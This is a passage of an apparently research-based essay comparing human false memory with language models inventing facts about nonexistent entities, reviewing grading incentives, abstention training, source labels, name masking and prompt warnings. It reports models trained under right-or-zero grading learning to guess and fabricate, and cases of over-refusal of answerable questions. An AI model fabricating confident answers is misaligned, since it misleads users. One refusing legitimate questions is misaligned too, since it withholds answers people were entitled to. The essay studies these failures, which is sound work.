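A forced choice between two words reduces the role of the criterion, because the person only has to pick the word with stronger evidence. In 2018, Jou and colleagues paired lures with words from the list, and false recognition fell sharply but did not disappear. The format accounts for part of this fall, since a person who found both words equally familiar would pick the lure only half the time. Cooper and colleagues used both methods on lists with neutral themes and lists with negative ones, such as words related to "hurt". Each method reduced false recognition, but people still accepted more negative lures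 than neutral ones. Bias therefore seems to explain some of the errors on word lists, and memory seems to explain the rest. Miller and colleagues themselves accepted that both could contribute.

### Free and forced report

People also control which of their memories they report. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith studied this in the 1990s using general-knowledge questions, so their work is a closer match for language models than studies that use word lists. Participants first had to answer every question and rate their confidence, a procedure called forced report. They then went through the questions again under free report, where they could leave blanks and earned or lost money for each answer they gave.

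Some participants lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one, while others lost ten times as much. The second group volunteered fewer answers, and a larger share of them were right. In both groups, people's confidence in an answer almost completely determined whether they volunteered it. Being allowed to leave blanks helped much less when Koriat and Goldsmith chose questions whose obvious answers were wrong, because people felt sure of their errors and reported them.

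Free report can therefore remove guesses but not confident errors. Lu and colleagues' instruction to answer only if sure worked much like free report. By this standard, the inventions that the instruction removed from Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were guesses, unless the model also stopped answering questions about real subjects.

### One-off facts and exam grading

Alexander describes the incentive to guess informally. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze it mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, with separate explanations for pretraining and for the later training that turns the pretrained model into a chatbot.

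For pretraining, they compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this sorting, by calling a statement valid if it gives it more than a certain probability. If the model sorts badly, it must also produce errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. The ratio is usually small, since a person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and δ is usually small because pretraining reduces it. If a model cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones, its sorting error approaches one half and its error rate approaches 1.

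How many such facts there are depends on how often the training text repeats each one. The argument extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, and uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. In the exact version,

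error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, where *s* is the share of one-off facts and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* = 0.2, a billion examples and a δ of zero, the minimum is 18.9%. With only 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than *s* and the formula sets no minimum at all.

This result does not apply directly to nonexistent things. It assumes that users ask about the same subjects as the training text, each with one correct answer, but nobody wrote about "Methods in Intelligent Human". It also covers only facts that follow no pattern, whereas Lu and colleagues found more invented answers where a general rule could supply one. That finding fits the guessing account in another way, because a test-taker should guess more readily when a rule makes a correct answer more likely.

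The explanation for the later training is more relevant here. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that always answer.

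As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60% it expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. Under the same formula, Koriat and Goldsmith's equal penalty corresponds to a threshold of 50%, and their tenfold penalty to one of about 91%.

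OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models when it announced the paper. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If only correct answers count, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each wrong answer also loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

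### Objections to the grading account

*Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's earlier mathematical bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Adding an assumption about how probable the unseen statements are removes this dependence on size, so the objection is to how much has to be assumed.

Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Their minimum applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text, and further training can break that match. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers.

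The claim that public tests encourage models to invent answers rests on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment that changed only the grading. Developers also have other reasons to discourage models from saying they don't know. One Astral Codex Ten reader remarked that nobody would pay to run an AI that told everyone it didn't know. If users prefer confident answers, new scoring rules will remove only part of the pressure to guess.

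A penalty does not always discourage guessing either. Another reader described a British mathematics contest with five options per question that gives 4 points for a right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. The threshold for answering is 20%, the same as the chance of a random guess being right, so anyone who can rule out one option gains on average by guessing.

### Training models to abstain or to state their confidence

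Developers can put such penalties into training itself. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. They reported 28.9% fewer hallucinations than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and a 21.1% improvement in a score that combines correct answers with the avoidance of false ones.

Penalizing wrong answers can also teach a model to refuse too much. Suppose a model gets 30% of its training questions right but cannot distinguish them from the rest. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, answering everything averages −0.4 points per question. Refusing everything scores 0, so the model does better by always refusing. This training works well only if the model can already distinguish what it has learned from what it has not.

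Damani, Puri and colleagues instead trained models to state a confidence *q* with each answer, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The reward was

*r* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that has a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%, so bluffing costs it points. On questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.03. Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62% compared with 63%.

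This reward does not teach a model to abstain. A model asked about an invented conference could give a date and add that it was 2% confident. PhantomBench would count that reply as an abstention, although the user would still have read a made-up date.

Nguyen and colleagues' classifier doesn't require retraining the model, since it only decides whether to let the answer through. It also worked on unfamiliar sets of questions and on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. It reduced needless abstentions, whereas the probe that Obeso and colleagues used to stop answers removed about half of the correct ones. The questions may explain the difference, because it is easier to notice that a passage lacks an answer than that one's own memory does.

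### A vaguer answer

A person who is unsure of a date can also say "in the nineties". Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) asked people to answer questions about quantities with both a narrow and a wide range, then let them choose which to report. People tended to report the narrow range if they were confident enough in it, and the wide one otherwise. They did not simply choose the answer most likely to be right, because a very wide range is uninformative.

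In August 2026, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco tested whether language models do the same in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they have grounds for. For example, someone who doesn't know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria might say only that he was born in Australia.

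The researchers used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and publicly available training text. They took facts about real people, companies and products, and replaced the names with similar made-up ones. In a sample, the real names typically appeared hundreds of times or more in the training text, and the made-up ones at most twice. The models then completed sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in".

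Probes on models with more than 2 billion parameters separated real from made-up names with an AUC above 0.9. Other probes predicted, just before the answer, whether it would be specific or general. But the models overwhelmingly gave specific answers for both kinds of name. When the researchers compared the probabilities of ready-made completions, larger models assigned a higher probability to a false specific one than to a true general one. The smallest models assigned a higher probability to the general ones, perhaps because they had learned few rare names to produce.

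Developers had not trained these models as chatbots or rewarded them for exam scores, so grading cannot explain the preference. The more likely cause is the training text, in which "was born in" usually precedes the name of a place. This makes the comparison slightly unfair, because a model may give a completion such as "his hometown" a low probability just because hardly anyone writes it, whatever the model has stored about the person.

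A general answer works well for rare real things but poorly for invented ones. "Somewhere in Europe" may be true of a small conference that took place, but for the invented "Methods in Intelligent Human" it is as false as naming a city. A general answer about an invented conference is safe only if it also leaves open whether the conference exists, which amounts to abstaining.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

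*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is. For a nonexistent thing there is no knowledge to have, so certainty is what remains. A guess should come with low certainty and a false memory with high certainty. Four experiments could tell them apart:

| Experiment | Expected if the model guesses | Expected if it has a false memory |
|---|---|---|
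| Pair an invented name it described with a rare real name, and ask which is real | It usually picks the real one | It often picks the invented one |
| State a rising penalty for wrong answers | Inventions soon disappear, while answers about well-known things remain | Inventions persist as long as equally confident true answers |
| Measure known-entity features on the invented name | Activity resembles that for unknown names | Activity resembles that for known names |
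| Retrain the model with a penalty for errors but no new facts | Inventions fall, and the choice between paired names stays accurate | Inventions fall only if true answers fall too |

The most useful test is to have the model choose between a real name and an invented one, because a low criterion for answering cannot explain a wrong choice. In signal detection theory, the share of correct choices is Φ(*d′*/√2), which is 92% for a *d′* of 2 and 76% for a *d′* of 1. The real names should be rare, since a famous one would make the choice too easy. Asking the same question repeatedly is less informative, because a model that is guessing may give the same answer every time if one answer is the most common, as "United States" is for landmarks.

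Existing results suggest that many of the inventions are guesses rather than false memories. For example, GPT-OSS 20B gave locations for names it had declined to call real, and the Pythia models gave birthplaces for unfamiliar people. Claude's error about Karpathy fits false recognition better, but Karpathy is a real person. Nobody appears to have run the paired-name test on the invented names that models describe most confidently.

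## Remedies applied during learning

Some ways of reducing false memory change how people study. Psychologists have shown people a picture with each word, made them solve a puzzle to find the word, or repeated the whole list. Developers can similarly choose what text a model trains on and how often. But if many of a model's inventions are guesses, improving its memory of real things may help less than teaching it when not to answer.

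### Pictures and anagrams

Israel and Schacter (1997), in *Pictorial encoding reduces false recognition of semantic associates*, played recordings of 14 lists of related words to Harvard students. As each word played, one group saw it in print and another saw a line drawing of the thing it named. The students then judged which test words had been on the lists. The table shows how often they accepted each kind of word in two experiments:

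| Test word | First: print | First: drawing | Second: print | Second: drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 73% | 76% | 79% | 78% |
| Lures for studied lists | 47% | 17% | 66% | 35% |
| Lures for lists they had not studied | 27% | 4% | 28% | 8% |

The drops in false recognition for studied lists are large, equivalent to about 2.0 and 1.6 standard deviations, although the groups had only 12 and 18 students. *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults* (Schacter, Israel and Racine, 1999) found that drawings also helped older adults, who are more prone to this error. Pictures may not work in every format, however. A later study, *False Recognition*, paired them with printed words instead of recordings and found no evidence of a reduction.

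Another method is to make people work out each word. In *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020) had one group of students read words such as "thread" aloud, while another group solved anagrams of the same words, such as "terhad". Solving an anagram directs attention to the individual word and away from the theme of the list. Across two experiments with 132 students, those who solved anagrams accepted 48% of the critical lures, compared with 62% for the readers. The anagram group also accepted fewer of the other related new words (14% against 23%) and recognised more of the studied words (85% against 80%).

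False recognition fell by about 0.75 standard deviations, averaged over both kinds of new word. Solving an anagram took six to eight seconds on average, much longer than reading a word, so some of the benefit may have come from extra study time.

### Better encoding or stricter judgement

These methods, known as distinctive encoding, could work at either of two stages. During study, attention to individual words might weaken the links between them, so that "sleep" comes to mind less. At the test, people might judge more strictly, reasoning that they would remember a drawing of a word if they had seen one. Psychologists call this rule the distinctiveness heuristic. Israel and Schacter thought it explained most of their result, because students who saw drawings also rejected more words unrelated to the lists.

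*Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory* (Huff, Bodner and Fawcett, 2014) describes three ways to separate the explanations. In one, people study half of the lists with pictures and half without. Weaker links should reduce errors only on the picture lists, while a stricter standard should reduce them on all the lists. In another, researchers tell people to accept related words as well as studied ones. People then have no reason to judge strictly, so any remaining reduction in errors should come from the study stage.

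The third method uses signal detection theory to calculate two numbers for the critical lures:

*d′* = z(lures accepted, studied lists) − z(lures accepted, unstudied lists)

λ = −z(lures accepted, unstudied lists)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A lower *d′* means studying the list did less to make the lure seem familiar. A higher λ means a stricter response criterion.

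In Israel and Schacter's second experiment, students who saw print accepted 66% and 28% of the two kinds of lure, which gives a *d′* of 1.00 and a λ of 0.58. Those who saw drawings accepted 35% and 8%, which gives a *d′* of 1.02 and a λ of 1.41. On these averages, the whole improvement came from stricter judgement. Stricter judgement doesn't quite explain everything, though, because students in the first experiment also reported fewer vivid memories of the lures, even after the researchers allowed for the overall fall in false recognition.

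Huff and colleagues combined nine sets of results and found that distinctive encoding worked at both stages, lowering *d′* for the lures by 0.57 standard deviations and raising λ by 0.53. Their reanalysis of Schacter, Israel and Racine's results suggested that younger adults improved by judging more strictly, and older adults by forming weaker links during study. The method assumes that a low rate of accepting lures from unstudied lists reflects careful checking, but the rate alone cannot establish this.

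### Restating facts in different words

The nearest counterpart in training is to present each fact in several forms. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions and answers about a collection of documents, including some questions and answers that combined passages from related documents. They then continued training Qwen 2.5 models on both the original documents and the new text.

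Some of the documents were fictional and had appeared after the models' original training, so the original training data could not have included them. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 24.8% of questions about these documents correctly after training on the originals with their titles attached, and 31.9% after training on the restatements as well. On questions about scientific papers, its score was almost the same without the restatements (65.7 out of 100) as with them (66.6).

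Restatement and distinctive encoding can both improve memory for studied material, but probably in different ways. Restatement makes a fact easier to retrieve from a question whose wording differs from the original text. A drawing gives a word a detail that other words lack. Huang and colleagues' method also strengthens the links between related documents, whereas an anagram draws attention away from such links.

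Developers can also keep geographic information, such as web addresses, in a model's training text. *MAPLE* (2026) found that this gave a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answers depend on location. The paper suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions such as "Who is the president?" Such labels help when a question has several true answers that depend on place or time, but a question about an invented conference has no true answer.

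The distinctiveness heuristic might carry over better. If a model stored many details about every real conference, having none about "Methods in Intelligent Human" would be stronger evidence that the conference doesn't exist. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on made-up conferences, one with a single description of each and the other with many, then ask both about further conferences that neither had seen. If the second copy fabricated less, richer memories would have helped it recognise gaps in its knowledge.

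### Studying the same material again

Repeating a list gives people more chances to learn its words, but it also brings to mind again the lure, a related word that was not on the list. Benjamin (2001) found that younger adults accepted fewer lures after studying lists three times than after studying them once, while older adults accepted more. Kensinger and Schacter (1999), in *When True Memories Suppress False Memories*, gave older adults five rounds of study and testing and found no reduction in false recall or false recognition. Earlier studies had found that several rounds greatly reduced both.

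The effect of repetition also depends on how long people see each word. *Repetition Can Have Similar or Different Effects on Accurate and False Recognition* found that false recognition kept rising with repetition when words appeared for a fiftieth of a second, but rose and then fell when they appeared for two seconds. Fuzzy-trace theory can explain this difference, because a brief glimpse may convey the gist of a list without leaving the verbatim traces that people need to reject a lure.

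Repetition could reduce errors by helping people notice during study that "sleep" is missing. People might instead demand more evidence before accepting any word that fits a list they know well. Starns, Hicks and Marsh tested both explanations in three experiments in *Repetition effects in associative false recognition* and concluded that such changes in the standard of evidence are the exception.

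PhantomBench's names resemble conjunction lures, which are test items that join parts of studied items. Someone who has studied "blackmail" and "jailbird" might wrongly accept "blackbird". *Study repetition and the rejection of conjunction lures* compared words shown twice with words shown 8 or 16 times. Repetition changed the error rate when people had to answer quickly. It appeared to have no effect when they had longer, but a further experiment showed that this was illusory. These results would make sense if repetition makes the parts more familiar but also makes the original words easier to remember, so that the two effects cancel out when people have time to check.

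Frequent facts also leave a stronger trace in a language model, but repeating the same text is an inefficient way to create one. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on their fictional documents and then tested how often it could name a document's title:

| Training | Given the whole document | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with titles | 27.0% | 7.8% |
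| The same text, repeated more often | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| Documents and varied restatements | 95.2% | 54.2% |

Extra repetition made the model much better at completing a text it had seen, but no better at answering a different question using what it had learned. The test covered memory for titles, so it is only indirect evidence about how frequency affects whether a model invents things.

Repetition in training can also cause errors. In Yuji Zhang and colleagues' experiments on overshadowing, repeating a common statement more often caused models to give its ending in place of a rarer one. In both people and models, repetition can strengthen a tempting wrong answer as well as the right one. But the remedy seems to work differently in models. A person can notice that a 15-word list lacks "sleep", whereas a model cannot check trillions of tokens and notice that a particular conference is missing.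 More text about a rare, real conference could teach a model about it, but this can't be done for a conference that never existed, because there is nothing about it to repeat.

### Labels that say where a fact came from

According to the source-monitoring framework, people who notice who said something, or where they read it, should later have more details to check a memory against. The drawings in Israel and Schacter's experiments worked partly as source labels, because remembering a drawing showed that its word had been on a list. But labels do not always protect people, because Coane and colleagues report that people confidently assign sources even to critical lures.

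Developers can add source labels to a language model's training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) did this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document had an identifier made from the first letters of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained the model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite identifiers. They tested it on the other half.

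When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. Putting the identifier only at the beginning or end of the document worked poorly. The researchers suggest that the model then linked the identifier with the whole text, so a single fact was not enough to retrieve it. An identifier at the end worked if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier, as a person might recall the surrounding conversation to work out who said something.

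Real documents proved harder. Huang and colleagues used titles as identifiers for Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and the fictional documents. The table shows what percentage of the 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct:

| Training | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|
| Citation examples only | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title after each section of text | 2.4% | 2.4% |
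| Title after each fact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Varied restatements with titles | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Repeating the label after each fact, which had worked on simple biographies, barely helped here. Restatements helped far more, although they added about seven times as much text as the original collection contained. In a separate test on the fictional documents, about 40% of the model's citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the true one did, so the model was not just choosing titles that sounded right. GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for its answers about the scientific papers but cited none of the correct papers, probably because nobody had trained it to connect facts with their titles.

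Huang and colleagues also allowed their models to cite only titles that existed in the collection. This prevents invented citations, but a model asked when "Methods in Intelligent Human" began could still make up a date and attribute it to a real paper. Most of the models' citations were wrong even when the question had an answer.

Naming a broad source is much easier. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets and taught them to name the dataset behind each answer when the prompt contained a special marker. Both models were right about 96% of the time. The developer could also make a model refuse questions related to a dataset by naming that dataset in the prompt, with almost no effect on other questions. This could be useful if a dataset turned out to contain false claims.

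This accuracy does not show that the models remembered learning anything. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and fictional authors, so the subject alone could reveal the source. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that sorted the answers was slightly more accurate, at about 98%. The trained models kept their accuracy when they could answer only with a letter, which left the classifiers little text to analyze, but the models could still identify the subject from the question.

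Source-labelled training produces something similar to human source memory, but people infer a source from what a memory is like, while the model learns to generate a source label from the content of its answer. For this training to help prevent false recall of nonexistent things, the model would also need to learn when no label applies. Researchers could test this by adding "no source" as a possible reply and asking the model about both real and invented names.

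### Learning what one does not know

Knowing what one doesn't know should also reduce false claims, since Atir and colleagues' easy quiz increased overclaiming by making people feel more knowledgeable. Fine-tuning, which is further training on example questions and replies, can give a model a wrong sense of what it knows. Suppose a reply correctly gives the birthplace of an obscure painter about whom the model has learned nothing. The person who wrote the reply sees it as teaching a fact, but it may also teach the model to give a birthplace when it has no information about one.

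In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model on mixtures of facts it could already recall and facts it could not. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could have answered from its earlier training. Stopping the training early avoided much of the harm. The study does not show that such training makes models describe nonexistent conferences, because it measured errors about real things, and the new facts may have disrupted recall of old ones without teaching the model a general tendency to invent things.

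A developer can instead train the model to reply "I don't know" when it hasn't learned the answer. The training examples have to match what that particular model has learned, so a set that helps one model can harm another. If the model has learned a painter's birthplace, an "I don't know" example trains it to withhold a correct answer. An example that gives the birthplace trains the model to invent answers if it hasn't learned that fact.

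Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used each model's own mistakes to find its gaps. They fine-tuned five small models on half of a set of questions, tested them on the other half, and replaced every wrong answer with "I don't know the answer". They then fine-tuned the models on the corrected set. For comparison, they also had the models abstain whenever the probability of an answer fell below a threshold:

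| Method, average for five standard models | Attempted answers that were correct | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | 41.6% | 24.9% |
| "I don't know" examples | 52.7% | 19.9% |

These figures imply that the examples cut the share of questions the models answered wrongly from about 34% to 18%, but also removed a fifth of the correct answers. The benefit may have been limited because the method relabels only wrong answers, which leaves lucky guesses as examples to imitate. The models also seem to have had supporting text to read, so this is a weaker test of gaps in parametric memory.

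Developers must update refusal examples if later training adds or erases facts. Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention, as in *TruthRL*, avoids this problem because it grades the model's current answers, so refusals reflect its present abilities rather than examples chosen earlier.

This remedy may work in much the same way as its human counterpart. Ferrando and colleagues found that a chat model's refusals relied partly on a distinction between known and unknown names that the model had learned before chat training. Refusal examples could therefore teach the model to use this distinction to decide when to say "I don't know", much as a person can learn not to answer when a name is unfamiliar. If the model lacks this distinction or gets it wrong, refusal examples will mostly make it more cautious about everything.

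### Training models not to recall

In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues went further and tried to build models that remember almost no facts about named things. Before training, a program replaced the names of people, places, organisations and events with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A person kept the same placeholder throughout a document but could have a different one in the next, so the model could learn how sentences and arguments work without connecting facts to names. Dates and numbers stayed in the text.

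The researchers trained small models from scratch on the masked text and trained matching models on the original. They then fine-tuned both kinds on each test. When someone asked the masked model a question, the program masked the names in the question and any supporting text, then restored them in the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters:

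| Test | Standard model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, with supporting text | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD, with supporting text | 50.5 | 53.9 |

The masked model lost nearly all its ability to answer from memory and became slightly better at using text it was given. The gains were larger when the text came from an imperfect search. On one set of questions, a masked model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.9, compared with 35.7 for its standard counterpart, and abstained on 19% of the questions instead of 11%. When searching was optional, the masked model searched more often, and its rate of unsupported answers fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

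Cohen and colleagues say that the gains with text found by search were 20–25%. Their figures show gains of that size on two of the three sets of questions, but only about 6% on the third, a fact-checking test. All the models were small and learned from at most 20 billion tokens, so it is unclear how much a large commercial model would gain. The drawback would be considerable, since the model would have to look up even basic facts such as the capital of France.

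This remedy has no close human counterpart. Even a librarian who habitually checks every fact could not have learned to read without also learning who some people are. Patients with amnesia may depend on notes, but they do so because of an injury, not as a way to avoid mistakes.

Masking could remove one cause of invention. A real conference and an invented one would both reach the model as something like "EVENT1", so neither name could seem familiar. However, the masking program missed between 10% and 13% of names in the training text, and the missed names were more likely to be rare. It would also leave many of PhantomBench's invented technical terms unchanged, because they don't name particular people, places or events.

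A masked model might still guess, because dates remained in its training text. It could learn that a year usually follows "EVENT1 began in" as readily as a standard model learns this pattern from real names. Cohen and colleagues report no test on invented things. A useful experiment would be to ask both kinds of model questions that presuppose such things exist, without supporting text. If the masked models still supplied dates, their answers could hardly be false memories of the events.

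## Remedies applied at the moment of recall

A person about to accept "sleep" as a studied word may still reject it after a warning, a more specific question or an extra second of thought. Most of the similar remedies for language models don't change the model's weights, so anyone who writes a prompt or builds software around a chatbot can try them.

### Warning people about the missing word

Gallo, Roberts and Seamon (1997), in *Remembering words not presented in lists*, gave lists of related words to three groups. One group knew nothing about the error, another was told to avoid false recognition of any kind, and a third learned beforehand that people tend to accept critical lures. The third group accepted fewer lures than the other two, so specific information helped more than a general request to be careful. But they still accepted many lures, and they reported specific memories of these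 as often as of the words they accepted from the lists.

A warned person can do well on such a test simply by rejecting any word that sums up a list. McDermott and Roediger (1998), in *Attempting to Avoid Illusory Memories*, blocked this strategy by including the critical word in half of the lists. They explained the error to participants, told them to notice whether the critical word appeared, and tested them on a single word straight after each 15-word list. The warning reduced the error, but people were still poor at saying whether the critical word had been there.

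The timing of the warning also matters. *Associative false recognition occurs without strategic criterion shifts* (Gallo, Roediger and McDermott, 2001) found that a warning before study considerably reduced false recognition. A warning after study helped only when none of the lists contained its critical word, and had little effect when half of them did.

People who are warned before they hear the list can work out during it that "sleep" is the theme and note that the word is missing. If the warning comes afterwards, they can only become suspicious of every word that fits a theme. *Effective Warnings in the Deese-Roediger-McDermott False-Memory Paradigm* (Neuschatz, Benoit and Payne, 2003) provides evidence for this explanation. Warnings given before the list substantially reduced false recognition on lists whose missing word most people could identify.

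Other results fit less well. *Do instructional warnings reduce false recognition?* (Westerberg and Marsolek, 2006) reported that early warnings improved performance equally for critical lures, other related words and unrelated words, which suggests that warned people simply paid more attention. *Strategic Processes In False Recognition Memory* (Heit, Brockdorff and Lamberts, 2004) reported that an early warning made people more reluctant to accept any word but didn't help them tell lures from studied words. The lists in that study mixed several themes in random order, so participants may have found it hard to notice that a particular word was missing.

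Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011), in *The Strategic Nature of False Recognition in the DRM Paradigm*, argue that people accept lures because they apply a lenient criterion. They propose that people use only two criteria, with the lenient one for words that seem related to a studied list. If so, a late warning can make people stricter about all related words, but not about the lures alone.

### Warning a model that something may be invented

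A prompt reaches a model after its training, so a warning in a prompt corresponds to a warning after study, the less effective kind.

*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average to 44%. The best model, GPT-4o, improved from 53% to 23%.

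In signal detection terms, GPT-4o's improvement equals a shift of about 0.81 standard deviations, close to the 0.84 that Miller and colleagues produced in people by telling them to avoid words that seemed related to a list. This shift, too, may lead to more rejections of real items. If the prompt only made GPT-4o stricter, and the model had previously accepted 95% of real tests and diseases, it would now accept about 80%. A study that measures only elaboration on invented details cannot show whether this happened.

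When a model is cautious, a low rate of false answers can conceal many wrongful refusals. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test called HalluLens, in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest share of false answers among the questions it attempted but wrongly refused 56.77% of the questions that had an answer. HalluLens was not a test of warnings.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) designed a test that could measure both effects. They wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as worded, because they either named a nonexistent package or asked for something mathematically impossible. They also wrote 91 similar requests that were possible, often by replacing the invented package with a real one. Without a special warning, 17 open models wrote unfounded code in 54% of their replies to the impossible requests. They wrongly refused in only 1 of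 their 1,547 replies to the possible ones, so they had room to be more cautious.

Adding a warning to both kinds of request would show both the good and the harm it does. The real packages should include rare ones, for the same reason that McDermott and Roediger put the critical word in half of their lists.

### Asking where a memory came from

Researchers can also change the question. In Jacoby and colleagues' work on false fame, asking students whether a name had been on the earlier list stopped them from mistaking familiarity for fame. In *Test-induced Priming Impairs Source Monitoring Accuracy in the DRM Procedure*, Dewhurst, Knott and Howe found a similar effect with word lists. People are more likely to accept the critical lure as old when a test shows several studied words before it, but this increase disappeared when participants had to say whether a man or a woman had spoken each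 word.

Not every question about origin helps. Gallo, Weiss and Schacter (2004), in *Reducing false recognition with criterial recollection tests*, showed 24 students unrelated words in black letters. After each word came either the same word in large red letters or a picture of the thing it named, and some words appeared once with each. The students then took three tests. They first judged whether they had studied each word at all. In the other tests, they accepted a word only if they remembered it in red, or only if they remembered its picture. A second experiment, with 24 more students, showed each red word three times. The table gives the percentage of words accepted:

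| Test word | First: studied? | First: in red? | First: as a picture? | Second: studied? | Second: in red? | Second: as a picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Studied only in the other form | – | 31 | 14 | – | 35 | 10 |
| Studied in both forms | 70 | 46 | 56 | 82 | 70 | 54 |

Asking about red letters did not reduce false recognition of new words, while asking about pictures nearly eliminated it. Both questions demanded specific memories, and both made students reject more of the words they had studied.

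### Asking first whether the thing exists

A model usually cannot identify which document a fact came from, so the closest practical check is to ask it whether the thing exists. Software could ask this first and pass on the user's question only if the model answers yes. With GPT-OSS 20B, this check could cut the fabrication rate on PhantomBench's "where" questions about invented entities from about 80% to less than 5%, provided the model classified the names as it did when asked only whether they were real. Jung and Gonen asked the two questions separately, so nobody knows whether the results would hold when one follows the other. It is also unknown how many real but obscure things the check would block.

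The software has to act on a doubt expressed in the model's answer, because the model can still go on to write the code. Of the unfounded replies that Dasu and colleagues collected, 19% contained a warning that something might not exist or might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. They suggest withholding the code when the model's reply contains such a warning.

*Shared Imagination* (2024) found a similar gap with fictional passages. Models often identified a passage as fictional when asked directly, but chose an added option for fictional content much less often when answering multiple-choice questions about it.

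The wording of a request may change how much checking a model does. The models Dasu and colleagues tested wrote unfounded code for 64% of requests worded as examples for internal documentation, compared with 44% of those worded as a quick question. Each request had only one wording, so some of the difference may come from other differences between the requests. However, the wordings ranked in the same order by rate of unfounded code after the researchers allowed for the type of request.

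*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes models worse at answering questions in general. A model can also give false information by telling a user that a real conference never took place.

### "I would remember that"

People can reject a false memory by recalling something that seems to rule it out, a strategy called recall-to-reject or, in fuzzy-trace theory, recollection rejection. For example, a student who remembers seeing the word "dragon" in red might conclude that it did not appear as a picture. Gallo, Weiss and Schacter made this reasoning unreliable by showing some words both in red and as pictures, so the low error rate on their picture test needs another explanation.

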